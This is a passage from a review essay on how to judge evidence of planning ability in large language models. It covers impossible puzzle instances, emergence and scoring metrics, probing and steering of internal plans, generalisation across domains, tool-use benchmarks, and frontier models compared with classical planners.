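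The researchers could have found this out before testing any model. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) counts 2²ⁿ⁺¹ possible states for n pairs, before excluding unsafe ones. For six pairs, that is only 8,192 states, which a simple program can search completely.

Lawsen claims that models received zero for correctly recognising these puzzles as impossible, but he quotes no answer in which a model did so. It is doubtful that they did, since the models tested by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues usually proposed plans for impossible tasks. An impossible puzzle is useful in a test only if the grader accepts "there is no solution" as the right answer and counts any proposed plan as a false claim.

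Shojaee and colleagues dropped these instances too and replied that most models had already failed at three pairs, which is solvable. That is a good reply for the models they tested, but Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with any of the solvable puzzles that used a boat for two, including the one with three pairs. The early collapse was therefore a weakness of particular models rather than of reasoning models in general.

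### When does a failure count against planning?

A failure counts against a model's planning ability only once the researcher has excluded the other likely causes.

| Other cause | How to exclude it |
|---|---|
| The instance is impossible | Solve it with a planner or an exhaustive search first |
| The answer doesn't fit | Calculate the length of the shortest solution and leave ample room for reasoning |
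| The model didn't attempt the task | Read a sample of the answers and list refusals and skipped work separately |
| The grader misread or rejected a good answer | Check the rejected answers by hand or with a second validator |
| The model lacked information | Give it the current state and the history that the task requires |
| Small slips added up | Test single steps and short stretches, and record where the first error occurs |

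After these checks, the remaining failures in Apple's study are on Tower of Hanoi with eight disks and the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs. The eight-disk result is evidence that the models could not reliably carry out a long procedure. It is weaker evidence that they could not find a plan, because the procedure for Tower of Hanoi is well known and fixes every move. The three-pair result is more relevant to planning because the solver has to find a safe order of crossings.

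Successes need the same checks as failures. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks and reports very high accuracy, but ran too few trials for firm statistics. The models had probably seen that program many times, since it is a standard exercise, and the same few lines work for any number of disks.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report that Gemini took 100 pairs across the river in a boat for four, and they count this as strong reasoning. But everyone can cross in 197 trips if two pairs repeatedly go over and one pair brings the boat back. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so this method never risks breaking the safety rule. Gemini had far more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where the method doesn't work.

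## What would show that planning emerges as models grow?

Small errors add up, so a model can seem to fail abruptly when a puzzle gets slightly larger. The same effect can make planning seem to appear suddenly once a model reaches a certain size.

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is absent in small models and present in large ones. Scores stay near chance up to some model size and then climb well above chance, so the rise can't be predicted by extending the trend from the small models. In arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, the smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero, and the score jumped at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training). The main table in their 2022 paper also lists exam questions and following instructions, but no planning task.

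### How a smooth gain turns into a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) objects that a sudden jump in performance can come from how answers are scored. If a model gets each token right with probability p, its chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is about pᴸ. The same applies to a plan for building a tall stack of blocks, where every action must be right. As models grow, p can rise smoothly while pᴸ stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. The expected number of wrong tokens, about L(1 − p), falls steadily over the same range.

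Here is what that means for plans of two lengths.

| Accuracy per step | Average correct steps out of 20 | Complete 4-step plans | Complete 20-step plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 14 | 24% | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 16 | 41% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 66% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 81% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 96% | 82% |

When the model's accuracy per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, it gets only 1.8 more steps right on average in a 20-step plan, but its success rate on the whole plan rises from about 12% to 82%. On four-step plans, the success rate rises from 66% to 96%. A researcher can therefore make the jump look bigger by choosing longer plans.

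A small test exaggerates the effect. The model in the first row would complete about eight 20-step plans in 10,000. On a test of 100 instances, it would score zero 92% of the time, and a researcher might report that the ability was absent.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked their explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With all-or-nothing scoring, performance jumped suddenly as the models grew, but it improved smoothly when the researchers scored the same answers by the number of wrong digits. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model did better than chance under all-or-nothing scoring. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both all-or-nothing. That share is weaker evidence if most of the tests use those metrics, but the arithmetic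 results are hard to explain any other way.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. In planning, one wrong action can make later ones impossible, while a detour may do no harm. The table therefore shows how a jump can arise but doesn't predict any real model's score.

Planning also needs a different smooth metric. Counting the differences from a reference plan would penalise valid alternatives and give a lot of credit to the invalid three-block plan from the first section, which has the right actions in the wrong order. It is better to show the model many separate states, ask for one action in each, and have a planner check whether the action is permitted and shortens the distance to the goal. Researchers can then report this per-step accuracy alongside coverage for every model size to see whether it predicts coverage. If coverage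 grows much faster than per-step accuracy predicts, something else has changed, such as the model's ability to notice and repair its own mistakes.

### Is the jump real for users?

Someone who needs a working plan gains little from one with 18 correct steps out of 20. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute is partly about what a metric means for mastery of the task. For this user, the rise from 12% to 82% in valid plans is a real and large improvement. The improvement matters less if a validator can pick out the valid plans, since the user would then need about eight attempts on average at 12% and 1.2 at 82%.

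However, a large gain for users can still be predictable, and it doesn't have to come from a new mechanism. Anyone who had measured per-step accuracy in the smaller models could have predicted this gain. Coverage alone is enough to show that complete 20-step plans became common between two model sizes, but not that the larger model acquired a new ability.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models gave increasing probability to the correct answers while their scores stayed near chance. They argued that errors over a long answer can't be the whole explanation, because jumps also occur in tasks where the model only has to pick one option. But those tasks are also scored as either right or wrong, so with two options, a model can raise the probability of the right one from 10% to 45% without changing its score. When Schaeffer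 and colleagues rescored Google's LaMDA models with a metric based on these probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

Some jumps in performance remain when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two continuous metrics on two sets of exam questions, and both improved only after the model's pre-training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had fallen below a certain level. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty, and no choice of metric removes that limit. Both results are good counterexamples to the view that every jump comes from the scoring, but neither concerns planning. A limit on layers also matters less when a model writes out its working, because it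 can spread a long computation over many tokens.

### Separating size from everything else

A claim that planning emerges with scale should rest on more than two similarly trained models of different sizes, which usually come from one family. Two sizes can show an improvement but not whether it was sudden. Even the four GPT-3 models leave a gap between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and a smooth rise within that gap would look like a jump.

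"Size" also has more than one meaning. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as the company's earlier model Gopher, but training it took a similar amount of computation because it was trained on more text. It is best to report both parameters and computation, since these two models are far apart on the first measure and close together on the second.

Results from one model family may not hold in another. In the arithmetic test, performance jumped at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for LaMDA. In a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 failed at every size when given one example, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type, later succeeded at 540 billion parameters, so anyone who had studied only GPT-3 would have wrongly concluded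 that scale does not help on this test.

The training method can move the threshold too. Wei and colleagues describe a study in which extra training on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at 68 billion. Soon afterwards, other researchers got the same benefit in smaller models with a different design. For the same reason, the rise in planning scores from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 doesn't show how planning changes with model size alone.

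Comparisons across model sizes should also control for how much reasoning a model writes before it answers. Among LaMDA models, asking for step-by-step reasoning helped with mathematics problems only in the largest ones, so the size at which an ability seems to appear depends on the prompt. A larger reasoning model may also write more before it answers. Qin and colleagues suggest that extra size and extra written reasoning may both help by allowing more intermediate computation. If so, a small model that writes a long answer could match a large one that writes a short answer. Researchers should therefore test every size with the same token limits, and also with reasoning switched off where the model allows it.

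### In-context learning as a rival explanation

In 2023 Lu and colleagues proposed that many apparently emergent abilities are really one ability, in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) develops this idea with a simple case. The prompt lists "1 + 3 = 5" and "7 + 12 = 20" and then asks for 8 + 3. Meta's Llama 3 70B picks up the rule of adding one to the sum and answers 12.

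That was a base model, trained only to predict text. According to Bonial and colleagues, Lu's team found that base models could solve reasoning tasks only when the prompt contained examples. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, can solve them without examples. The proposed explanation is that both kinds of model use the prompt to find relevant patterns from their training and extend them to the new problem, but instruction tuning lets a plain request replace the examples. If so, this general skill would be what grows with scale, and planning would be just one use of it.

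Researchers can test this explanation on planning by running base and instruction-tuned models of each size, with and without exemplars. The invented Blocksworld success rates below would fit the explanation.

| Parameters | Base model, no exemplars | Base model, two exemplars | Instruction-tuned model, no exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 8 billion | 1% | 14% | 11% |
| 70 billion | 2% | 58% | 55% |

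The base models barely improve without exemplars, and the other two columns rise together. If the first column also climbed to 50%, learning from examples could not explain the gain. However, a base model without exemplars may score zero because it continues the question instead of answering it, so the researcher needs to count those responses separately from wrong plans.

Even if the results matched this table, attributing them to in-context learning would leave open what improves with size. It may include the ability to work out a plan from rules that appear only in the prompt. Bonial and colleagues accept that their account would be incomplete if a model could still apply a method after changes to the prompt that rule out help from its training data. OpenAI's o1-preview came close to meeting that condition when it solved 37.3% of Blocksworld instances with newly invented random names.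 But it may have recognised the structure of Blocksworld under the new names, so this result counts against their account without refuting it. Some of their evidence for the limits of language models is also old, such as a test of noticing social blunders in which the best models, from the Flan-T5 family, scored 0.4 and children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82.

### Looking for plans inside a model

Test scores can't establish whether a larger model plans differently or just makes fewer mistakes. Some researchers therefore study a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They look for latent planning, planning that the model does not write out.

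*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation of a word or idea that causes it to produce that word or idea later (forward planning). The same representation must also cause the model to write a context that prepares for that word or idea (backward planning). The second condition excludes many easy cases. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas", but that representation doesn't cause it to write "is", which would come next whatever the capital was.

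Hanna and Ameisen's main test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. They used 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, 105 of which called for "an", and tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a", the 4B and 8B models did progressively better, and the 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

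To find out why, the researchers used transcoders, existing auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into features, each of which should ideally respond to a single concept. In the 14B model, an "accountant" feature was active before the article and strengthened other features that favour "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the model less likely to choose "an" correctly. Multiplying them by five in cases the model had got wrong made it much more likely to choose "an", while boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Planning features also worked in the 4B and 8B models, but fewer of them were active when those models failed.

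A second task supports the idea that the small models lacked planning rather than knowledge. After reading that there were five dogs and that four of them left, a model had to continue "Now there" with "is" or "are". The small models subtracted correctly but produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". Models with 8 billion parameters or more always chose "is" when it was the correct word.

The experiments are sound, but they don't show a sudden jump. Performance on "an" rose smoothly in the middle sizes, and even the flat part of the curve may be a result of the scoring. The researchers counted only the model's top choice, so a small model that raised the probability of "an" from 5% to 45% would still have scored zero. Plotting the probability itself would show whether the scoring caused the flat part. Training mattered as well as size. Base versions of the models did slightly better on "a"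 and "an", but even the largest often failed to choose "is", unlike its instruction-tuned version.

One word is also a very short distance to plan ahead. To test longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the first lines of 985 rhyming couplets. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for another, the 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so there was forward planning. But the models did not write the rest of the line to lead up to the rhyme. A model steered towards the new rhyme found one about as often when given its original second line, without the last word, as when given the line it had written under steering.

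In simple stories, boosting the feature for a particular word sometimes led a model to write a whole fitting phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, only 10% of outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding text to it. The researchers conclude that these models rarely plan several words ahead. That conclusion applies to one model family, and 14 billion parameters is small by current standards. An earlier study, however, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme in advance and built the line towards it.

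Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning. If a model fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway. Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs might encourage planning more, because the model then has to continue from its own bad choices. This would be another reason to separate the effects of model size from those of training method.

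### Decoding a plan and changing it

Other studies use a weaker test. They train a probe, a small separate network or regression, to predict something about the model's future text from its current activations. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, used probes on activations recorded just before the model began its answer. The probes predicted the answer's length, the animal that would appear in a story and the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning, all better than chance, and the paper calls this planning.

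Successfully predicting a model's later output with a probe is not enough to show planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far in advance, though the model just adds two each time. In the story test, the opening sentence might mention a forest, which makes an owl likely. A probe that detects the forest could then predict the owl before the model has settled on any animal. A useful control would be a second predictor that sees only the prompt's text. If it did as well as the probe, the activations would contain no extra evidence of a plan.

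Hanna and Ameisen tested the animal result by intervening on the models' activations. They first confirmed that probes could predict the animal fairly well in some models, including Llama 3 8B. They then replaced the activations at the last token of one prompt, at every layer, with those from the last token of another. If the inserted activations had contained the plan, the story should have featured the animal from the prompt they came from. That happened less than 10% of the time in every model, and most stories kept their original animal. The model could still read the earlier words of its own prompt, so it may have stored a plan elsewhere or chosen the animal later. In either case, the information the probes found mostly did not determine the animal. Dong and colleagues themselves leave open whether these representations influence the text.

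They also report that probes work better on larger models within a family, but that this pattern doesn't carry over from one family to another. Two of their four families had only two sizes. Larger models also have more activations at each layer, which gives a probe more inputs to predict from, so better predictions need not mean more planning.

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) measured how well a model's activations predicted its later output as it wrote an answer. Two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, wrote sequences of 60 guesses at people's heights. The activations predicted the next few numbers well but were much less useful beyond that. Predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the sequence went on, until they explained nearly 80% of the variation for one model and almost all of it for the other. The researchers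 attribute this to the model starting with an uncertain plan and settling into a steadier one as it reads more of its own text.

The regression results have simpler explanations than planning. The models ran at temperature 0, which may have made their numbers fall into predictable patterns. Each regression also used only 69 sequences, with at least 3,584 activations as possible predictors, and the paper reports no test on sequences left out of the fitting. In a second experiment, the models continued lists of random numbers, and their first few numbers were often too low before they corrected themselves. This is evidence that the start of an answer can be a poor guide to the rest, but it doesn't show that a plan caused the correction.

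Dong and colleagues found a different pattern, in which predictions were good at the start, worse in the middle and better again near the end. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Yan and colleagues fitted a new regression at each position, while Dong and colleagues reused probes trained on the prompt. The dip in the middle could mean that the model had lost its plan, or only that it now stored the information in a form the probes couldn't decode.

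The 2026 study of cognitive maps by Qin and colleagues has the strongest causal evidence of this group. It tested 11 models from three families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on 14 kinds of relationship. A typical prompt states that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and that Beth has a daughter, Carol. A second prompt describes Daisy, Eve and Fiona in the same way. The researchers replaced the activations for the first mention of Beth with those for Eve and then questioned the model. It answered as if Eve had taken Beth's place, with Alice as her mother and Carol as her daughter. The model therefore seems to store the structure of the family separately from the names.

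In another experiment, researchers changed a small set of stored values to plant a false memory. The model still identified Beth as Alice's daughter but now named Daisy as Beth's mother. These answers contradict each other, so the edit had changed only one direction of the relationship. A probe could have detected the names in the activations, but it could not have shown that the model used them this way.

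Interventions have weaknesses too. A large change can push a network into a state it never reaches in normal use. Hanna and Ameisen found that steering too hard made models repeat the target word or put it where it didn't fit. Using random features as controls and testing several intervention strengths reduces this concern.

### From internal plans to planning tasks

None of these four studies measured how many planning problems a model can solve. Choosing "an" before "accountant" involves no starting state, permitted actions or goal state. The family problems come closer, because the models mostly stored separate links and combined them when asked, much as a planner combines actions into a route. But these problems involved only three people and two links, and the model never had to choose between routes or undo a step. Models above roughly 10 billion parameters solved them easily, while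 far larger ones, such as GPT-4, still failed at simple Blocksworld problems.

A model can represent the goal correctly and still make an illegal move, such as picking up a block that has another on top of it. A reasoning model could also find a valid plan without any hidden representation of the later steps, by writing down the position of every block after each move.

An experiment could connect the two kinds of evidence by changing a model's activations while it solves a planning task. In the three-block example, C starts on A, so the plan has to begin by unstacking C and putting it on the table. A researcher could replace the activations that represent C's position with ones from a prompt in which C is already on the table. If the model plans from that representation, it should skip those two actions and start by picking up B. Repeating this across several model sizes in at least two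 families, and measuring each model's coverage on ordinary instances, would show whether the mechanism and the ability grow together.

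## When can the ability be called general?

A model could get steadily better at Blocksworld with scale and still be unable to plan in any other domain. Even a perfect score may show only that it can follow a fixed procedure of putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks, which takes no search.

### Domains with a recipe

Other common test domains have recipes too. In Spanner, a man walks from a shed to a gate, where he has to tighten loose nuts with spanners he picks up on the way. Each spanner works once, and he can't walk back. The recipe is to pick up every spanner and then use a different one on each nut.

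Language models can find such recipes. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025) describes a method in which the model is told that the domain has a simple strategy requiring no search, then is asked to state the strategy and turn it into a program. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), Stein, Jain and colleagues also asked the model to prove that the program solves every instance, using Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol produced a program and a valid proof for 12 of 13 commonly used domains. Earlier work had already found programs that solved these 13 domains, so they are not a random sample, and recipes are probably rarer among planning domains as a whole.

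Whether a recipe works also depends on which instances people generate. The one for Spanner works because the standard generator always makes a single one-way path with all the usable spanners on it. If the path forked and only one branch had enough spanners, the man would have to look ahead before choosing, even though the domain's rules would be the same. Researchers can test whether a model relies on a recipe by adding instances that break it. In Blocksworld, they can ask for the shortest plan, which the recipe often doesn't give.

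A model can reasonably use a recipe, and working one out from the rules of an unfamiliar domain is arguably more impressive than solving the domain's instances one by one. But using a recipe learned in training is not evidence that the model can plan in domains where it doesn't know the recipe or where none exists.

### What a general claim has to vary

| Feature | Example of a variation | What a fixed setting can hide |
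|---|---|---|
| Domain | Blocksworld, Logistics and domains written for the test | Reliance on one domain's recipe |
| Problem size | 5, 20 and 100 blocks | Losing track of many objects |
| Plan length | 10, 40 and 160 actions, all with 100 blocks | Small errors that add up |
| Wording | English, PDDL and invented names | Reliance on familiar phrasing |
| Visibility | All facts in the prompt, or only those the model has found so far | Trouble planning with missing information |

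*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* scores familiar and new domains separately and reports a large gap between them. A model with 1.7 billion parameters produced valid plans for 82.9% of new instances from its ten training domains, but for none from the two new domains, Rover and Briefcase. Versions trained with meaningless names, or on plans without time stamps and brackets, scored much lower on the familiar domains. Training with rewards from a validator didn't improve results on the two new domains.

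The result comes from one very small model with narrow training, so it is weak evidence of how well larger models generalise. It does show that a model can succeed in ten domains and still fail completely in an eleventh.

### SokoBench and the length of a plan

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) is designed to vary plan length and almost nothing else. It uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Ordinary Sokoban is hard because a badly placed box can block the way permanently, but these maps are corridors one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The player only has to keep moving in one direction, so the correct answer is one letter repeated the right number of times.

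The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long, in steps of 5. Each length came in four orientations, for a total of 80 maps. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b tried every map eight times, so each model had 32 runs at each length. The prompt included one worked example, and an answer counted only if it matched the correct sequence exactly.

All three models did well in short corridors, got much worse once the solution took more than about 25 to 30 moves, and failed almost completely in the longest corridors. GPT-5-mini's performance had an odd peak at 50 squares, which Monti and colleagues suspect came from memorisation.

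The failures may have a simpler cause than the fundamental limit on how far ahead these models can plan that the paper's summary suggests. In a second experiment, GPT-5-mini only had to describe the map in PDDL, and a conventional planner then found the plan. Accuracy improved only modestly, even though the planner can't go wrong in a corridor. Only 7 of 320 runs had syntax errors. In many of the other failures, the plan went in the right direction but stopped too early, which suggests that the model had described a corridor of the wrong length.

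The models were probably miscounting the squares, as Monti and colleagues conclude. They call the corridors a sanity check and warn that the results may not carry over to richer domains. A better test of the effect of plan length would number the rows and columns, so that the model doesn't have to count identical characters. It would also use maps of equal size whose shortest solutions differ in length and include some real choices.

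### Is planning one ability?

If planning were a single ability, a model that improved at one part of it should improve at the others too. *ACPBench* (2024) tests these parts separately, with seven kinds of yes-or-no or multiple-choice question about 13 domains. A later version, ACPBench Hard, has eight kinds, and the model must produce the answer itself. Here is what the eight could look like in the three-block example, where A and B are on the table, C is on A, and the goal is A on B and B on C.

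| Question | A correct answer |
|---|---|
| Which actions are permitted now? | Unstack C from A; pick up B |
| What changes if the hand unstacks C from A? | The hand holds C and is no longer empty; A becomes clear; C is no longer clear or on A |
| Where does the invalid plan from the first section first break a rule? | At step 5, "pick up B" |
| Which action would bring the goal closer? | Unstack C from A |
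| Which steps of a longer plan are unnecessary? | Picking up B and putting it straight back down |
| Which fact can never become true? | A is on A |
| Which action can never become possible? | Stack A on A |
| Which fact must every valid plan make true on the way? | A is clear |

A fact that every valid plan must make true is called a landmark.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models from the Qwen, Google Gemma and IBM Granite families on 1,040 questions, 130 of each kind. The models answered directly, after written reasoning, or as agents that kept notes in files about what they had explored and ruled out. A few of the smaller models could not run properly as agents.

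To analyse the answers, they used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here, each combination of a model and a way of answering counts as one test-taker. With a single ability θ and a question of difficulty b, the chance of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

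If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 50%. If its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, the chance is 73%. Under this formula, a model that is more likely than another to answer one question correctly is more likely to answer every question correctly.

With two abilities, each question has two difficulties, and the model has to succeed on both counts:

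p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

An alternative formula, p = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d), adds the abilities, so strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. Hypothetical models illustrate the difference, with all difficulties set to zero.

| Model | θ₁ | θ₂ | Chance if abilities add up | Chance if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 88% | 53% |
| Lopsided | 3 | −1 | 88% | 26% |
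| Lopsided, with θ₁ improved | 5 | −1 | 98% | 27% |

Under the product formula, the lopsided model gains almost nothing from getting even better at what it already does well.

### Why two abilities fitted best

Huang and colleagues fitted these formulas to most of the answers and used the fitted formulas to predict the rest. They also calculated the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises a formula for having more parameters. Lower values are better for both the prediction error and the AIC.

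| Formula | Prediction error | Correct predictions | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | 0.3571 | 84.7% | 21,244.7 |
| Two abilities, added | 0.3528 | 84.7% | 23,032.8 |
| Two abilities, both necessary | 0.3249 | 86.1% | 20,978.2 |
| Three abilities, all necessary | 0.3208 | 86.2% | 22,823.8 |
| Four abilities, all necessary | 0.3194 | 86.3% | 24,773.3 |

Going from one ability to two brings most of the improvement in prediction error, but only if both are necessary. The paper also cites a stricter criterion, the BIC, in favour of two abilities, but this part of the argument is unsound. For a formula with k parameters and n observations, the BIC exceeds the AIC by k(ln n − 2), so the published values imply that n was 9, even though each test-taker answered about a thousand questions. If n were 10 or more, the BIC would favour one ability.

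The case for two abilities therefore rests mainly on the predictions, which are only 1.4 percentage points more accurate than with one ability. The one-ability formula is also the simplest of its kind, since it assumes that all questions separate strong models from weak ones equally well. A more flexible version might close part of the gap.

Huang and colleagues call one of the abilities operational reasoning. It covers whether an action is permitted, what it changes and where a plan breaks a rule. They call the other structural enumeration, and it covers landmarks and which facts and actions are out of reach. The estimated effects of model size and way of answering on the two are very different:

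| Change | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| One unit more of log model size | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Written reasoning instead of a direct answer | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Agent with notes instead of a direct answer | +1.97 | −1.19 |

If this pattern is real, the average over all eight kinds of question could keep rising while one part of planning did not improve. The pattern would also help explain how a model can do well at Blocksworld and badly elsewhere. The Blocksworld recipe requires the model to know which actions are permitted and to keep track of the blocks, but not to work out what cannot be reached.

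### Doubts about the second ability

The flat results for structural enumeration may partly be a floor effect. Models correctly answered only 2.9% of the questions about actions that can never become possible, and questions that models almost always fail can't reveal a small improvement. Models got 63% right when the questions were yes-or-no and they wrote out their reasoning, but guessing would give 50%.

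All the models were open, and the largest had 27 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might behave differently. They also pool different model families in their regression and give no margins of error for it.

The researchers named the two abilities after seeing the fit. The names agree with the labels they had given each kind of question beforehand, based on the reasoning it seemed to need, but this is weak support because they wrote the labels themselves. A better test was to give Qwen3.5-27B a complete, verified list of what could be reached, which should help if its weakness was in producing such a list.

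| Question about | Own reasoning | With the complete list | Writing a program to make the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that can't become true | 56.9% | 70.0% | 35.4% |
| Landmarks | 53.8% | 52.3% | 22.3% |
| Actions that can't become possible | 6.9% | 10.0% | 7.7% |

The top row fits the explanation well, but the other two don't, because the list hardly helped there. Scores on landmark questions improved more, to 65.4%, when the model simply analysed its failures and tried again. There is decent evidence that these models' planning skills don't all improve together, but "structural enumeration" may still be a mixture of several difficulties.

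### Planning with tools

Many agents have to plan without seeing all the actions available to them. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark separate from PlanBench, tests this with 327 tasks in a simulated retail business that has 1,665 tools. In a simplified example, an agent that knows a customer's user ID and needs a refund status must first find the order and then the return request. The real tasks take at least five tool calls. At each turn, the agent can search for tools by describing the information it has or wants, call a tool it has found, or give a final answer.

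Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of ten models, at 77.06%, and GPT-5.4 scored 51.90%. Liu and colleagues then replaced some useful tools with broken or misleading ones, always leaving at least one route to the answer. GPT-5.4's score fell to around 30% when roughly one route was left, and to 11.36% when the remaining route was the longest one.

These scores depend on planning, but also on searching, reading tool descriptions, filling in arguments and noticing bad data. Katz and colleagues call this mixing of skills "capability entanglement". The clearest example here is GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had nearly the same score but usually failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 gave up in 77.3% of its failures, even though the prompt stated that every task was solvable. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 52.19%, and 90.8% of its failures ended in fruitless searching. GPT-5.4 might need more persistence and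 Gemini 3.5 Flash better judgement about when to stop searching, but their overall scores don't show this difference.

Liu and colleagues ran one useful control, using tasks that needed only a single tool call. Qwen3-8B solved 85.95% of those tasks but none of the full ones. If each step of a longer task succeeded at that rate, independently of the others, the model would still solve about 47% of five-step tasks and 26% of nine-step tasks. Basic trouble with tools can't explain why it solved none. It may have failed because it planned poorly or lost track in a long conversation.

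The tasks are also simpler than they look because an agent never loses information it has obtained, so no correct call can make a later one impossible. With unlimited turns, an agent could follow another recipe and call every working tool whose inputs it had until it found the answer. This fails only because the agent has 100 turns and has to find the tools first. A high score is therefore good evidence of efficient search in a partly hidden environment, but weak evidence of the planning that Blocksworld requires, where stacking a block too early gets in the way of the next step.

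*DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) removes the search for tools by giving models descriptions of all 26, for jobs such as flood prediction and damage assessment. Models must write out a complete workflow for each of 233 tasks. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 73.39%, and accuracy across models dropped sharply once a workflow had more than two steps. The first error was usually a wrong tool or wrong inputs and outputs.

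The overall score combines several skills. A simple baseline that followed the shortest path between compatible tools scored 51.07% on choosing tools but zero overall, because a workflow counted only if every input, output and connection matched the reference. Chen and colleagues therefore report accuracy for tools, parameters and connections separately.

Researchers can separate planning from other skills by running the same tasks with some of the work already done. For the retail tasks, they could show the agent only the tools it needs, or give it the correct sequence of steps to carry out. If accuracy jumps from 50% to 90% when the agent sees only the right tools, the main problem was finding or choosing them. If it jumps only when the agent also has the sequence, the main problem was planning. Researchers need a similar comparison for the surrounding software. *The Horizon Gap* (2026),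 a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists separating the software's contribution from the model's as an open problem.

### How broad a claim the evidence permits

| Evidence | Broadest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| High coverage in one domain that has a recipe | The model can solve that domain's usual instances, up to the tested size |
| High coverage there on instances that break the recipe | The model can plan in that domain, within the tested sizes and plan lengths |
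| High coverage in many familiar domains | The model can plan in those domains |
| High coverage in many new domains, with several wordings | The model can plan from unfamiliar rules when it has all the facts |
| A high score on a test with hidden tools | The model and its software can do that kind of job |
| The same, with controls for searching and tool use | The model can plan with incomplete information in that kind of job |

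For claims about new domains, the number of domains matters more than the number of instances. Suppose a researcher decides in advance to count a domain as mastered if the model solves at least 90% of its instances, and the model then masters all ten new domains. Even if those ten were a random sample, the result would be compatible, at the 95% level, with the model failing in about a quarter of all such domains. To bring that down to one in 20, the model would have to master 59 domains without a failure. Researchers rarely choose domains at random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

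## How do recent frontier models fare under these standards?

One study meets most of these standards. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, compared OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with LAMA, a strong conventional planner. The May 2026 revision, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, added newer Gemini models and older GPT models and compared them all with three planners. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 245 of 360 new tasks, compared with 234 for the best planner.

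### How the test worked

Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The tasks follow the competition's range of sizes, and many are very large. LAMA's longest plan for an elevator task has 1,438 actions.

Each prompt contained the task's PDDL files, a short checklist, and one solved task from each of two other domains, Gripper (in which a robot carries balls between rooms) and Logistics. The models had no tools and one attempt per task. VAL checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, regardless of length.

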